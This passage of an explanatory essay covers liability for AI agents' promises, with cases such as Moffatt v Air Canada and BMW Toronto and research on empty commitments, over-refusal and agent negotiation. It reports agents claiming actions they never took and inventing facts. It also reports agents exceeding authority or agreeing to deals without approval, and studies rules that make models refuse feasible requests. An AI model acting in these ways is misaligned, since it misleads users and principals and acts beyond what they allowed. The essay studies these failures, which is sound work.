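2. The chatbot's statement was inaccurate.
3. Air Canada was negligent, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. The correct page was one click away, but a customer has no reason to know which part of a company's website to believe.
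5. Moffatt lost money as a result, because they wouldn't have flown at short notice at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers thought this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called the submission remarkable and replied that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. Many accounts of the case wrongly attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada.

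Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and the tribunal's fee. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost, based on a fare of C$380 each way that an employee had mentioned by phone. The award appears to be C$20 too low because of two addition errors. By the prices listed in the decision, Moffatt paid C$1,640.36 and should have paid C$969.48, a difference of C$670.88. Air Canada wanted to deduct a C$200 goodwill coupon it had offered, but Rivers refused because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

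In *Moffatt*, Rivers awarded damages to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the chatbot's false statement. He didn't find a contract on the chatbot's terms or decide that a company must keep its chatbot's promises, although people often cite the case as proof of that. The award was close to what the chatbot had promised because Rivers took the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights. A customer who read the same answer and bought nothing would have had no loss to claim.

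The decision has limited force elsewhere, since a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the document that contains its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers didn't decide whether those terms would have protected it. The case also involved a chatbot that could only answer questions, whereas an AI agent with the right tools could issue a ticket or a refund.

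### A reversal that worked in the database but not in court

Section 14 of UETA and *Moffatt* concern promises that a business wants to escape, while in *Quoine v B2C2* the business had the technical means to undo the deal and used them. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using its own software. Because of a fault in Quoine's platform, B2C2 sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and restored both sides' account balances.

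Reversing the trades was technically easy for Quoine, which had the old balances and controlled the database. It could restore the earlier state without anyone's help, as Waghmare and Sufi require for exact restoration. But B2C2 sued, and in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal found that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades without B2C2's agreement. Four judges were in that majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

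Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. Under the law of mistake, it mattered whether B2C2 had known about the mistake. Since two programs had made the trades, the majority looked at the state of mind of the person who wrote B2C2's program. As Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains, the test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* adds that he had to be trying to take advantage of the mistake, and that anything he knew up to the moment of the trade counted. The majority found that his state of mind didn't meet this test.

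The test seems unlikely to work for AI agents. The judges were dealing with deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The engineers who trained a language model know nothing about the price of a particular pump, so their knowledge can't be decisive. A court might instead ask what the customer knew when it instructed its purchasing agent, or learned before the deal was complete. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but left the question to judges.

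### Obvious mistakes

A customer can't hold a seller to a price the customer knows is a mistake. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller had been discussing hare skins at a price per skin, then mistakenly offered them at a similar price per pound. A pound is about three skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have realised something was wrong.

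If the agent had quoted €4.80 for the €480 pump, the mistake would be obvious and the quote easier to undo. The €408 quote is only 15% below the list price and 5% below the rival's €430, well within the range of ordinary discounts, so the customer has no reason to suspect that the agent swapped two digits. Small errors are therefore often harder to undo than absurd ones, and an automatic price check is also most likely to miss them.

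Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law contains an optional rule on unexpected actions. The customer may not rely on the agent's action if the supplier couldn't reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the supplier didn't expect it. A business that has seen its agent misquote prices before could fail to meet the first condition, because a court may think it should have expected another error. The supplier in the €408 case would fail to meet the second condition.

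The rules on errors in section 10 of UETA give the supplier even less help. One rule, as worded in Counsel Stack's *Massachusetts Statutes*, lets a person cancel the effect of their own mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. This protects a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page, but it doesn't protect a business whose agent names the wrong price. The customer must return any goods and must not have benefited from them, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2006 Minnesota Statutes* (2006), and the parties can't agree to remove this protection.

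Another rule in section 10 applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors. For instance, a supplier and a regular customer could agree that both will compare any automated quote with the current price list. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too. If neither rule applies, the ordinary law of mistake does.

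### Bad faith and the 80% discount

In February 2026, someone who claimed to run a small business in the UK asked for legal advice on Reddit. According to the post, a customer had talked the shop's AI chat assistant into a 25% discount, then an 80% one, and placed an order worth more than £8,000. The owner expected to lose thousands of pounds on materials alone. When he tried to cancel, the customer gave him three days to reply and threatened to take him to small claims court (Hindustan Times, *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*).

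This story comes from a single anonymous post by one side, and nobody has verified it and no court has examined it. Hinojosa, describing the same post, adds that the customer spent about an hour persuading the chatbot and that the shop's ordering system rejected the discount code. She writes that the customer then paid a deposit and put the code in the order comments, and that the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

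If those details are true, the customer has a weaker case than Moffatt. Few people would believe that a small business wants to sell at a fifth of its price, and the rejected code was a clear warning. The customer also got the deposit back, which leaves little loss to claim for. Still, hard bargaining isn't bad faith, and a customer can reasonably accept a generous discount from a shop's official channel. A customer who tricks the chatbot has an even weaker case. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* mentions a user who manoeuvred a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a large car for $1, and who could hardly claim to have believed the offer.

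### Can a disclaimer prevent this?

A business might try to avoid all of these claims by printing "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window. Hinojosa thinks courts shouldn't accept general disclaimers like this, because the business would be inviting customers to trust the chatbot and then blaming them for doing so. *Moffatt* gives this view some support but doesn't settle the question. If a correct page one click away didn't make Moffatt's reliance unreasonable, a vague warning might not either.

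A specific condition has a better chance of keeping a quote from binding the company. If the agent writes "This price becomes binding when our sales team confirms it", the customer can see that the quote isn't yet an offer and what to wait for. But a person then has to confirm each price, which removes much of the benefit of letting an agent quote them.

Businesses that trade regularly can agree in advance on what happens after an error. UNCITRAL's guide gives the example of trading platforms whose rules let them reverse erroneous trades, the kind of right Quoine needed. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for companies that contract through automated systems. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved. Terms like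 these bind only the parties that sign them, so they are of little use against a new customer who has just received a first quote.

### BMW Toronto's C$27,162.79 offer

Zack Giacomelli bought a used BMW X3 from the dealer BMW Toronto in 2023. When it needed expensive repairs, he asked whether the dealer would buy it back, and received a text message from "Quinn from BMW Toronto". Quinn offered C$27,162.79, the amount he still owed on his car loan. Giacomelli asked for C$28,500. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable, that the team would consider it, and that they should "lock in today at 3:30".

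An employee then phoned to withdraw the offer and said the dealer would pay only C$20,000. Quinn was a chatbot. Giacomelli hadn't known this, and Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that the chatbot never told him. The dealer reinstated the original offer after the broadcaster CBC News contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted. News of the case spread in June 2026.

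The sales manager said that an employee had communicated the figures badly and the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the dealer's price. He added that the dealer had set up the chatbot only to pass on offers from people, not to negotiate. In future, employees will make these offers themselves.

No court was involved in the dispute reported in The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, though the headline suggests that somebody compelled the dealer to pay. Giacomelli might well have lost in court. Under common law, a counter-offer usually ends the original offer, so his request for C$28,500 may have left him nothing to accept. A court could instead treat that request as an enquiry, which would have left the offer open, but he still hadn't accepted it when the dealer withdrew it.

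He would have had a strong argument that the chatbot had apparent authority. The dealer had given it a human name, used it for real negotiations and let it book appointments, and C$27,162.79 wasn't an absurd price for the car. But authority to make an offer doesn't help if nobody accepts the offer in time. A negligence claim would also have been difficult, because nothing in the reports suggests that he spent money or gave up another buyer in the hours before the phone call. The dealer may therefore have had no legal duty to pay C$7,162.79 more than it wanted to, and may have done so to avoid bad publicity.

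### One wrong quote, corrected at four different times

On Monday at 10:00, the supplier's agent emails a customer an offer of ten pumps at €408 each. The correct price is €480. The customer also has a rival's offer of €430, which expires on Wednesday, and after that nobody will sell the pump for less than €480. Assume that the email was definite enough to be an offer and that the customer had no reason to suspect a mistake. The supplier's position depends on when its correction reaches the customer:

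| When the correction arrives | Is there a contract? | What the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the customer replies | No | Usually nothing |
| Tuesday, after the customer has accepted | Yes, at €408 | Ten pumps at €408, or about €220 if it refuses |
| Thursday, after the customer has accepted and paid a fitter €300 | Yes, at €408 | Ten pumps at €408, or about €720 if it refuses, plus the €300 if the fitter's visit is wasted |
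| Thursday, when the customer hasn't accepted but has let the rival's offer expire and paid the fitter | No | Possibly €500 to €720, plus the €300 if the fitter's visit is wasted |

The supplier can normally withdraw an offer if the withdrawal reaches the customer before the customer accepts. Deleting the email from the sent folder or correcting the price list has no effect. If the agent added "valid until Friday", it may also have committed the supplier to keeping the offer open until then. Under the UN convention that governs many international sales of goods, an offer that states a fixed time for acceptance may be irrevocable until that time. English law would usually still let the supplier withdraw, unless the customer had given something in return for the promise to keep the offer open.

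After acceptance, the customer may agree to cancel but doesn't have to. Courts rarely order a seller to deliver ordinary goods, so the supplier can in practice refuse and pay damages. These are meant to leave the customer as well off as if the supplier had kept the contract. On Tuesday the customer can still buy from the rival for €430 per pump, losing €22 on each. If it ignores the rival and later pays €480, it probably can't claim the whole difference, because a party has to take reasonable steps to limit its own loss. Honouring the quote would cost the supplier €720 in lost revenue. Paying damages would cost less, but the supplier may well lose the customer.

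By Thursday the customer has spent money, the rival's offer has gone, and each replacement pump costs €72 more than the contract price. If the replacements also arrive too late for the fitter, the customer can usually claim the €300, provided the supplier could have foreseen this kind of loss when it made the contract. If the supplier refuses to deliver, the same mistake now costs it €1,020.

**If the customer did not accept the quote**, it has to rely on promissory estoppel or negligent misrepresentation. Without the wrong quote it would have bought from the rival at €430, so believing the quote cost it €50 per pump, or €500 in total. Damages for negligence would cover roughly that amount, while a court that applied promissory estoppel as in *Drennan* might award the full €720. Both claims are uncertain because courts are often more cautious about careless statements between businesses than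 between an airline and a passenger, and they may expect a customer that wanted the price to have accepted it.

The supplier can correct the mistake most cheaply before the customer accepts. Acceptance may take a day if a buyer has to read the email and get a manager's approval, or a few seconds if the customer's purchasing software can accept offers by itself.

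## What do agents promise, and can they keep it?

The supplier could deliver ten pumps at €408, even if it would rather not. Agents also make promises they cannot keep. A chatbot may say "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine" even though it runs only when the user writes to it. The user trusts the chatbot and doesn't set an alarm, and no reminder comes the next day.

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define a commitment as an action that one party owes another once some condition holds and within some period, unless something releases the first party from it. They study commitments that an agent makes to its user about what will happen after its turn, that is, after it has replied and handed control back. They don't count "Let me check that" when a search follows immediately. Their main figures also leave out promises such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it", because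 the user's next message will start the agent again.

A commitment is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. This can happen for three reasons:

| Type of failure | Example | What the agent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "I'll email you the summary" | A tool that sends email |
| Temporal | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | A way to run again tomorrow |
| Agentive | "A colleague will call you back" | A way to give a colleague the task |

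An agent can fail its user even when it has the right tool. For example, it may promise a reminder at nine but never call its reminder tool, so no reminder arrives. Tang and colleagues call such a promise unanchored. The user can't tell it from an empty promise, which the agent has no tool to keep. The operator needs to know the difference, because adding a reminder tool won't help an agent that already has one and doesn't use it. An agent may also claim that it has already acted ("Done! Reminder set") when it has called no tool.

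An agent's promise is empty if the agent lacks the tools to keep it. A program that knows which tools the agent has can detect an empty promise from a single reply. If the agent is able to keep the promise, nobody can tell until later whether it will.

### Testing promises with and without tools

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request to remind the user about the rent, report when a software test finishes, or remember a shellfish allergy for next time. They sent these requests to four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each model played both a general assistant and a support agent for an invented utility company.

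The models worked in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a document search. The other three each added one further ability to the basic tools. Each setup also came in two variants, one that left the model to infer from its tools what it could do later and one that told it. The table gives the results for the general assistant when nobody told it:

| Setup | Replies that failed |
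|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets for human staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. In 41.2% of replies, the models declined or explained how the user could get the result themselves.

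Each added ability mainly removed the failures it addressed. A scheduler almost eliminated temporal failures, but the models kept promising to send emails and remember preferences. They also didn't always use the tools they had. With a scheduler, they failed to make the tool call for 7.6% of the feasible promises that needed one. With a memory, three of the four models falsely claimed to have saved something in 11% to 16% of their replies.

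OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools and never claimed an action that hadn't happened. But it also judged the replies, including its own, and ran with different settings. The gap is probably too wide to come from lenient self-grading alone, but the 4.4% figure is less reliable than the others.

The 45.9% may also be too high. Two people labelled a sample of the replies, and the automatic checker sometimes flagged an empty promise where they saw an honest refusal or a question. If the checker was wrong in every such case, the rate would still be at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the choice of requests. Just over half came from templates, and across both roles, 51.7% of replies to these failed, compared with 26.2% for commands that people had given to voice assistants and 12.0% for requests from a customer-support collection.

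Empty promises used to be rare in ordinary conversations with assistants. Tang and colleagues searched ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, when the assistants had no tools, and their checker flagged 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies. A person reviewed 49 of these and confirmed only seven. Few users in these conversations asked for anything to happen later, whereas every request in the benchmark involves a later action.

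### Three fixes and the requests they wrongly refuse

An agent could avoid every empty promise by refusing everything. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured over-refusal, the share of feasible requests that the agent declined. They tested three fixes:

- **Facts.** The instructions state what the agent can do after its turn, for example "You run only when the user sends a message."
- **Rules.** The instructions tell the agent to call the right tool immediately or say that it can't help.
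- **Rewriting.** The checker reads each reply before the user sees it, and the model rewrites any that fail.

| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | 7% |
| Facts | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Rules | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Rewriting | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Telling an agent the facts, such as that it won't run tomorrow, takes almost no effort and prevents many empty promises when the agent has no tools. It didn't help once the agent had a scheduler, because those facts alone don't make a model call the reminder tool. The rules prevented more failures, but they also made the models decline reminders they could have set.

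Rewriting looks best in the table, but the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, so failures it can't recognise were neither rewritten nor counted. Rewriting also raised over-refusal by five percentage points in the setup with a memory. Because it changes only the text, a user who asked for a reminder gets an honest answer but no reminder. The guard could perhaps make the missing tool call itself, but Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

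### Promises to customers

These rates describe promises to the agent's user, so they may not hold for promises to outsiders. Tang and colleagues exclude text that the agent writes on the user's behalf. If the pump supplier's agent drafts an email promising delivery on Friday, their checker wouldn't count the promise, even though the customer may plan around it.

The utility company's support agent is the closest comparison, because its users are the company's customers. Without tools, it failed in 30.6% of replies, a lower rate than the general assistant's. But 27.3% of its commitments were promises that a colleague or a team would act, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's. Giving it a ticket tool eliminated this type of empty promise. A business whose agent answers customers should give the agent a way to hand them to a person, and check that the agent uses it.

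Anthropic has let agents make commitments to real people, though mostly its own staff. In early 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that June that Claudius had quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 1 April it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which a language model cannot do.

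The shop did better in a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The newer models running it had better tools and were instructed to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. They quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Claudius still exceeded its authority, for instance by offering an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It backed off when another employee pointed out that it couldn't hire anyone.

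In this phase a second agent acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also supported a plan to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions months in advance, until an employee warned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A second copy of a model may therefore be a poor check on the first one's promises. But many of the customers were trying to trick Claudius, so these incidents don't show how often a shop with ordinary customers would have such problems.

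### Good deals, bad deals and who notices

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that agents for 69 employees agreed to 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The agents didn't ask for approval, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee received the same model of snowboard that he already owned. All the employees were volunteers, and Anthropic mentions nobody who refused to go through with a deal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone objects to a deal their agent made.

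Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some employees had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Yet employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model made them. A principal's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that their agent made good commitments, because the principal doesn't see the deal a better agent would have made.

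An agent can also agree to something its principal has expressly ruled out. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buyer and seller agents bargained over real products such as cars and electronics. The buyer had a budget, and the seller was not allowed to sell below wholesale cost. Qwen2.5-7B, the worst of nine models, broke the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For o4-mini, one of the stronger models, the figures were 3.0% and 0.3%.

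Some agents also paid more than the list price, often after the buyer's agent revealed a generous budget and the seller's agent raised its price to match. A seller using GPT-3.5 against a strong buyer earned 14% less than a strong seller did. All these models are old now, and Zhu and colleagues included budgets below cost to see whether the agents would walk away. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of supply-chain bargaining from August 2026, also found that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that made no sense for their own side (*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026)).

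Most principals give an agent more than one limit. Someone selling a bicycle might let the agent accept €100 or more, require it to ask about anything between €80 and €100, and forbid anything lower. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models with such limits in simulated refunds, bills, rentals and sales. The models agreed to terms below the absolute limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations. In 2% to 23%, they made a deal or shared a document without the approval they needed.

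Liu also had the principal tighten the limit during some negotiations. Of the agreements that followed, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. An agent that has offered a price may therefore still accept it after its principal has withdrawn permission.

Across all models, agents breached at least one duty to the principal in 48% of agreements. This figure includes disclosures, and most models revealed the principal's limit far more often than they broke it, so it isn't the share of deals that were unauthorised. The scripted counterparty also exploited every revealed limit, more aggressively than current models usually do. Liu didn't test the most capable commercial models.

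For one model, Liu added ordinary software that blocked any binding step lacking approval. It prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, though not the disclosures. The software could block these steps because the agents accepted deals through a separate command. An agent that negotiates by email can accept a deal in the middle of a sentence, with no separate command to block.

### Reliance without a contract

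A promise can do harm even when it creates no contract, because people stop looking for alternatives once they believe it. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to remind them to file an appeal due on Friday. If the agent says it can't set reminders, the user sets an alarm in a few seconds, but if it promises a reminder and never sends one, the user may miss the deadline. Unnecessary refusals therefore do little harm when the user has an easy alternative, and an operator may reasonably accept more of them where a missed deadline would do serious harm.

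The same thing can happen to a customer. The customer in the earlier example has a rival's offer of €430 per pump, valid until Wednesday, after which nobody will sell for less than €480. This time the supplier's agent names no price but writes on Monday, "A colleague will call you tomorrow with a better price than that". It doesn't tell any colleague. The customer waits, the rival's offer expires, and ten pumps now cost €500 more. The message was probably too vague to be an offer, and a court might award the customer nothing for that loss.

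The supplier may not notice when an agent promises a customer a call but never tries to open a ticket. The customer has no reason to complain until the call is late, and the agent's log contains no failed tool call. The only evidence is the promise in the agent's message.

An agent's partner can come to rely on even a hint of what the agent plans to do. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, counts a statement such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as a commitment if it is specific enough to shape a partner's expectations. In its example of a broken commitment, one agent announces that it will take no fiber, so its partner plans to use the fiber. The first agent breaks no contract when it then takes six units without warning, but its partner's plan no longer works.

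If a supplier's agent promises a customer a call, the supplier can't cancel that promise on its own. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) draws on philosophical work in which a promise gives its recipient the authority to demand the promised act and the power to release whoever made the promise. On this view, even if the supplier deletes the message or corrects the agent's instructions, it still owes the call until the customer releases it.

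But the supplier may still be able to keep the promise, which is an advantage over a disclosure. A person can often carry out an empty commitment, meaning one that the agent can't carry out itself. If an employee reads the conversation on Tuesday afternoon, they can phone the customer with a price below €430 before the rival's offer expires. A call on Thursday would be late, but a price below €430 would still keep the customer from losing the €500.

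## How does one agent output set off other automated systems?

If an agent promises a supplier a phone call, an employee has a day or so to make it, because the person who received the promise is willing to wait. A program that receives an agent's message, however, may act on it within seconds, producing new output that other programs read and act on in turn.

Suppose the pump supplier's agent handles stock and is running low on one model:

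1. The agent emails the manufacturer to reorder 400 pumps. It should have written 40.
2. The manufacturer's order software watches that mailbox. It recognises a regular customer and accepts the order.
3. The manufacturer's planning software finds too few motors in the warehouse and orders 400 from a motor maker.
4. The motor maker's software reads that order and books a truck.

The agent had permission to send reorders. It had no permission to buy motors or hire a truck, and it didn't need any, because each program acted with its own permissions. Many ordinary places can start a chain like this:

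| Where the output lands | What may happen next |
|---|---|
| A webhook, an address that one program notifies when something changes | The program behind the address starts its task within seconds |
| A mailbox with an automatic rule | Software forwards, files or answers the message |
| A code repository with a build pipeline | Software compiles and tests the code, and perhaps publishes it |
| A price feed | Other sellers' programs change their own prices |
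| Another agent's context | That agent treats the text as a fact or as an instruction |

In one version of this problem, which security engineers call the confused deputy, a program that lacks a permission asks a program that has it, and the second program treats the request as approved. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), agents built on language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. An agent can therefore cause actions through other programs that it isn't allowed to take itself.

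### Why the agent's log shows one harmless step

The supplier's log for that morning shows only that a reorder was sent to the manufacturer at 09:00 and delivered. The order for motors is recorded in the manufacturer's log, and the truck in the motor maker's. Anyone reviewing the agent's work sees a routine message to a known partner, and would notice that the quantity looks wrong only if they knew how many pumps the supplier needs.

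Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which an investigation of such a chain can fail. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but so long that nobody can find the decisive step. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logging helps with the first two problems, but it works best when one organisation runs every system in the chain, since the supplier has no right to read the motor maker's records.

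This also weakens Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because the estimate looks at each call separately. A correction to an inventory figure would probably count as an ordinary edit, even if another company's software places orders based on that figure.

### How many actions follow from one?

A simple model shows when a cascade stays small. Suppose each automated action triggers m further actions on average. The first action leads to m others, those lead to m² more, and so on, so the expected total, including the first action, is

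T = 1 + m + m² + m³ + …

Each of the m follow-up actions starts a cascade with the same expected size as the original, so T = 1 + mT. If m is below 1, this gives

T = 1/(1 − m)

With m = 0.5, the expected total is 2 actions, the agent's own and one more. With m = 0.9, it is 10. The total rises faster as m approaches 1, so an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 20. An organisation could cause that increase by connecting a few more programs to the same mailbox.

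If m is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit. Real cascades still end, because a budget runs out, someone intervenes, or the next program happens not to react. If the number of follow-up actions follows a Poisson distribution with an average (m) of 1.2, about 69% of cascades end early by chance, while the rest keep growing until something outside the model stops them. A principal who has seen a few chains end early therefore can't conclude that m is below 1.

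In the model, m is the same at every step, which is rarely true in practice. An email that only a person reads triggers no automated action, while a change to a popular software package may trigger thousands. The model also counts every action equally, whatever its size, so ten corrected stock figures count the same as ten orders for motors.

### Do errors grow or shrink as agents pass them on?

Passing work from one agent to another can reduce errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured unsupported and false claims in text that several agents refined one after another. In chains of three agents, the average score for such claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, or 0.644 times the original. Factual consistency and quality also fell slightly with each handover. This ratio of scores measures how much error remains in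 the text, so it isn't an estimate of m. Also, unlike order software, the agents in these chains had the job of improving what they received.

Errors can also become harder to remove once they are in a place that several agents use. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment. Four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. A Claude Sonnet agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with the list's name in a shared folder. Nobody sent the file to anyone, but the agents that found it took its name as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each agent lost more than eight hours of working time.

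The risk of a cascade depends on how the agents are arranged as well as how accurate they are. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a paper on medical agents, cites a study in which systems with one shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised systems absorbed local errors before they spread.

Agents may also follow each other more readily than people do. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated a well-known experiment on musical taste with large populations of agents. The agents recommended unfamiliar songs, and some could see how many recommendations each song already had. In the groups that saw the counts, a few songs drew far more recommendations than the rest, and it was hard to predict which. The agents' choices increasingly drifted from the songs'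 intrinsic appeal. They generally herded far more than people had, and their cascades corrected themselves less well. In terms of the simple model, m rose with every recommendation. The recommendations had no effect outside the experiment, so it measures influence, not damage.

### Trigger delay against detection time

How far a mistake spreads also depends on time. Each program in the chain reacts after some delay, and meanwhile someone may notice the mistake. If t₁ is the delay before the first program acts, t₂ the further delay before the second, and so on, step k happens when

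t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ < D

where D is the time from the agent's message until a correction takes effect. D covers noticing the mistake, deciding what to do and getting the correction to the right place.

In the reorder example, the manufacturer's order software reads its mailbox every 15 minutes and accepts the order at 09:15. The planning software runs on the hour and orders motors at 10:00. The motor maker's software books its truck at noon.

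| When the supplier cancels | What has already happened | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The email has arrived, but nothing has acted on it | Nobody, if the order software also reads cancellations |
| 09:30 | The manufacturer has accepted the order | The manufacturer |
| 11:00 | It has also ordered 400 motors | The manufacturer and the motor maker |
| 13:00 | The motor maker has booked a truck | Both of them and the haulage company |

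Cancelling at 09:10 instead of 09:30 saves the supplier a whole negotiation, but cancelling at 12:10 instead of 13:00 gains it nothing because no program acts in between. The supplier therefore needs to know which trigger comes next and whether its own checks happen before it. If the manufacturer replaced its 15-minute mailbox check with a webhook, t₁ would fall to about a second and no employee could cancel in time.

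A cancellation also doesn't automatically reach every system that received the original order. Software that reads orders may ignore an email headed "Please disregard", and the planning software might cancel the pumps but not the motors.

The two models can be combined. If every action triggers two more and each generation takes ten minutes, a mistake that someone catches just after an hour has led to 127 actions, counting the mistake itself. If each generation takes half an hour, the total is seven. Slower triggers don't change m, but they leave time for fewer generations before the correction.

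### Two pricing programs and a book at $23.7 million

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91. Eisen worked out why by checking the prices every day, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

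One seller, profnath, set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The prices rose by almost 27% per cycle and doubled in just under three days. Eisen recorded bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57 early on. Eight more cycles at that rate would raise it to about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

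The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much. At one cycle a day, a spiral starting near that level would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak, so both sellers may have gone seven weeks without checking their prices. Resetting the price doesn't remove the cause, so unless one of them also changed its pricing rule, the next spiral began from $106.23.

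In this case each price change triggered one other, so m was 1 and the chain had no natural end. Prices grew because of the size of the changes. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller's price had been fixed, and each seller's records would have shown a series of ordinary adjustments. Eisen thought bordeebook's rule made sense if the seller didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy after getting an order. The damage seems to have been slight, since buyers could see the price and choose a used copy.

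### A false tweet and a two-minute fall in the stock market

At about 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that the Dow Jones index of US shares lost 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes. Oil prices also fell, while gold and government bonds rose. The agency quickly announced that its account had been hijacked, and the Dow had recovered the full loss by 1:18 p.m.

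KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the fall removed $136.5 billion from the value of the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index. The value came back within minutes, so investors as a group didn't lose that sum. But someone who sold at the bottom and bought back ten minutes later lost money, and the recovery didn't return it.

No AI agent wrote the post, and the reports don't separate sales by programs from sales by people. The main evidence that programs were responsible is the speed of the fall. Joe Saluzzi, a trader interviewed the next day for *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop* (Zarroli, 2013), thought high-speed trading programs were almost certainly the cause. In *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015), the media researcher Tero Karppi points to systems that analyse what spreads on Twitter and make decisions before people can respond.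 Once prices were falling, programs that never read Twitter could also have reacted to the fall.

In this case, one short post was enough to trigger the sales, and the sender needed no access to a trading system. The agency corrected the post within minutes, which would be very fast for most organisations, but the first sales had come within seconds.

### From an issue tracker to users' computers

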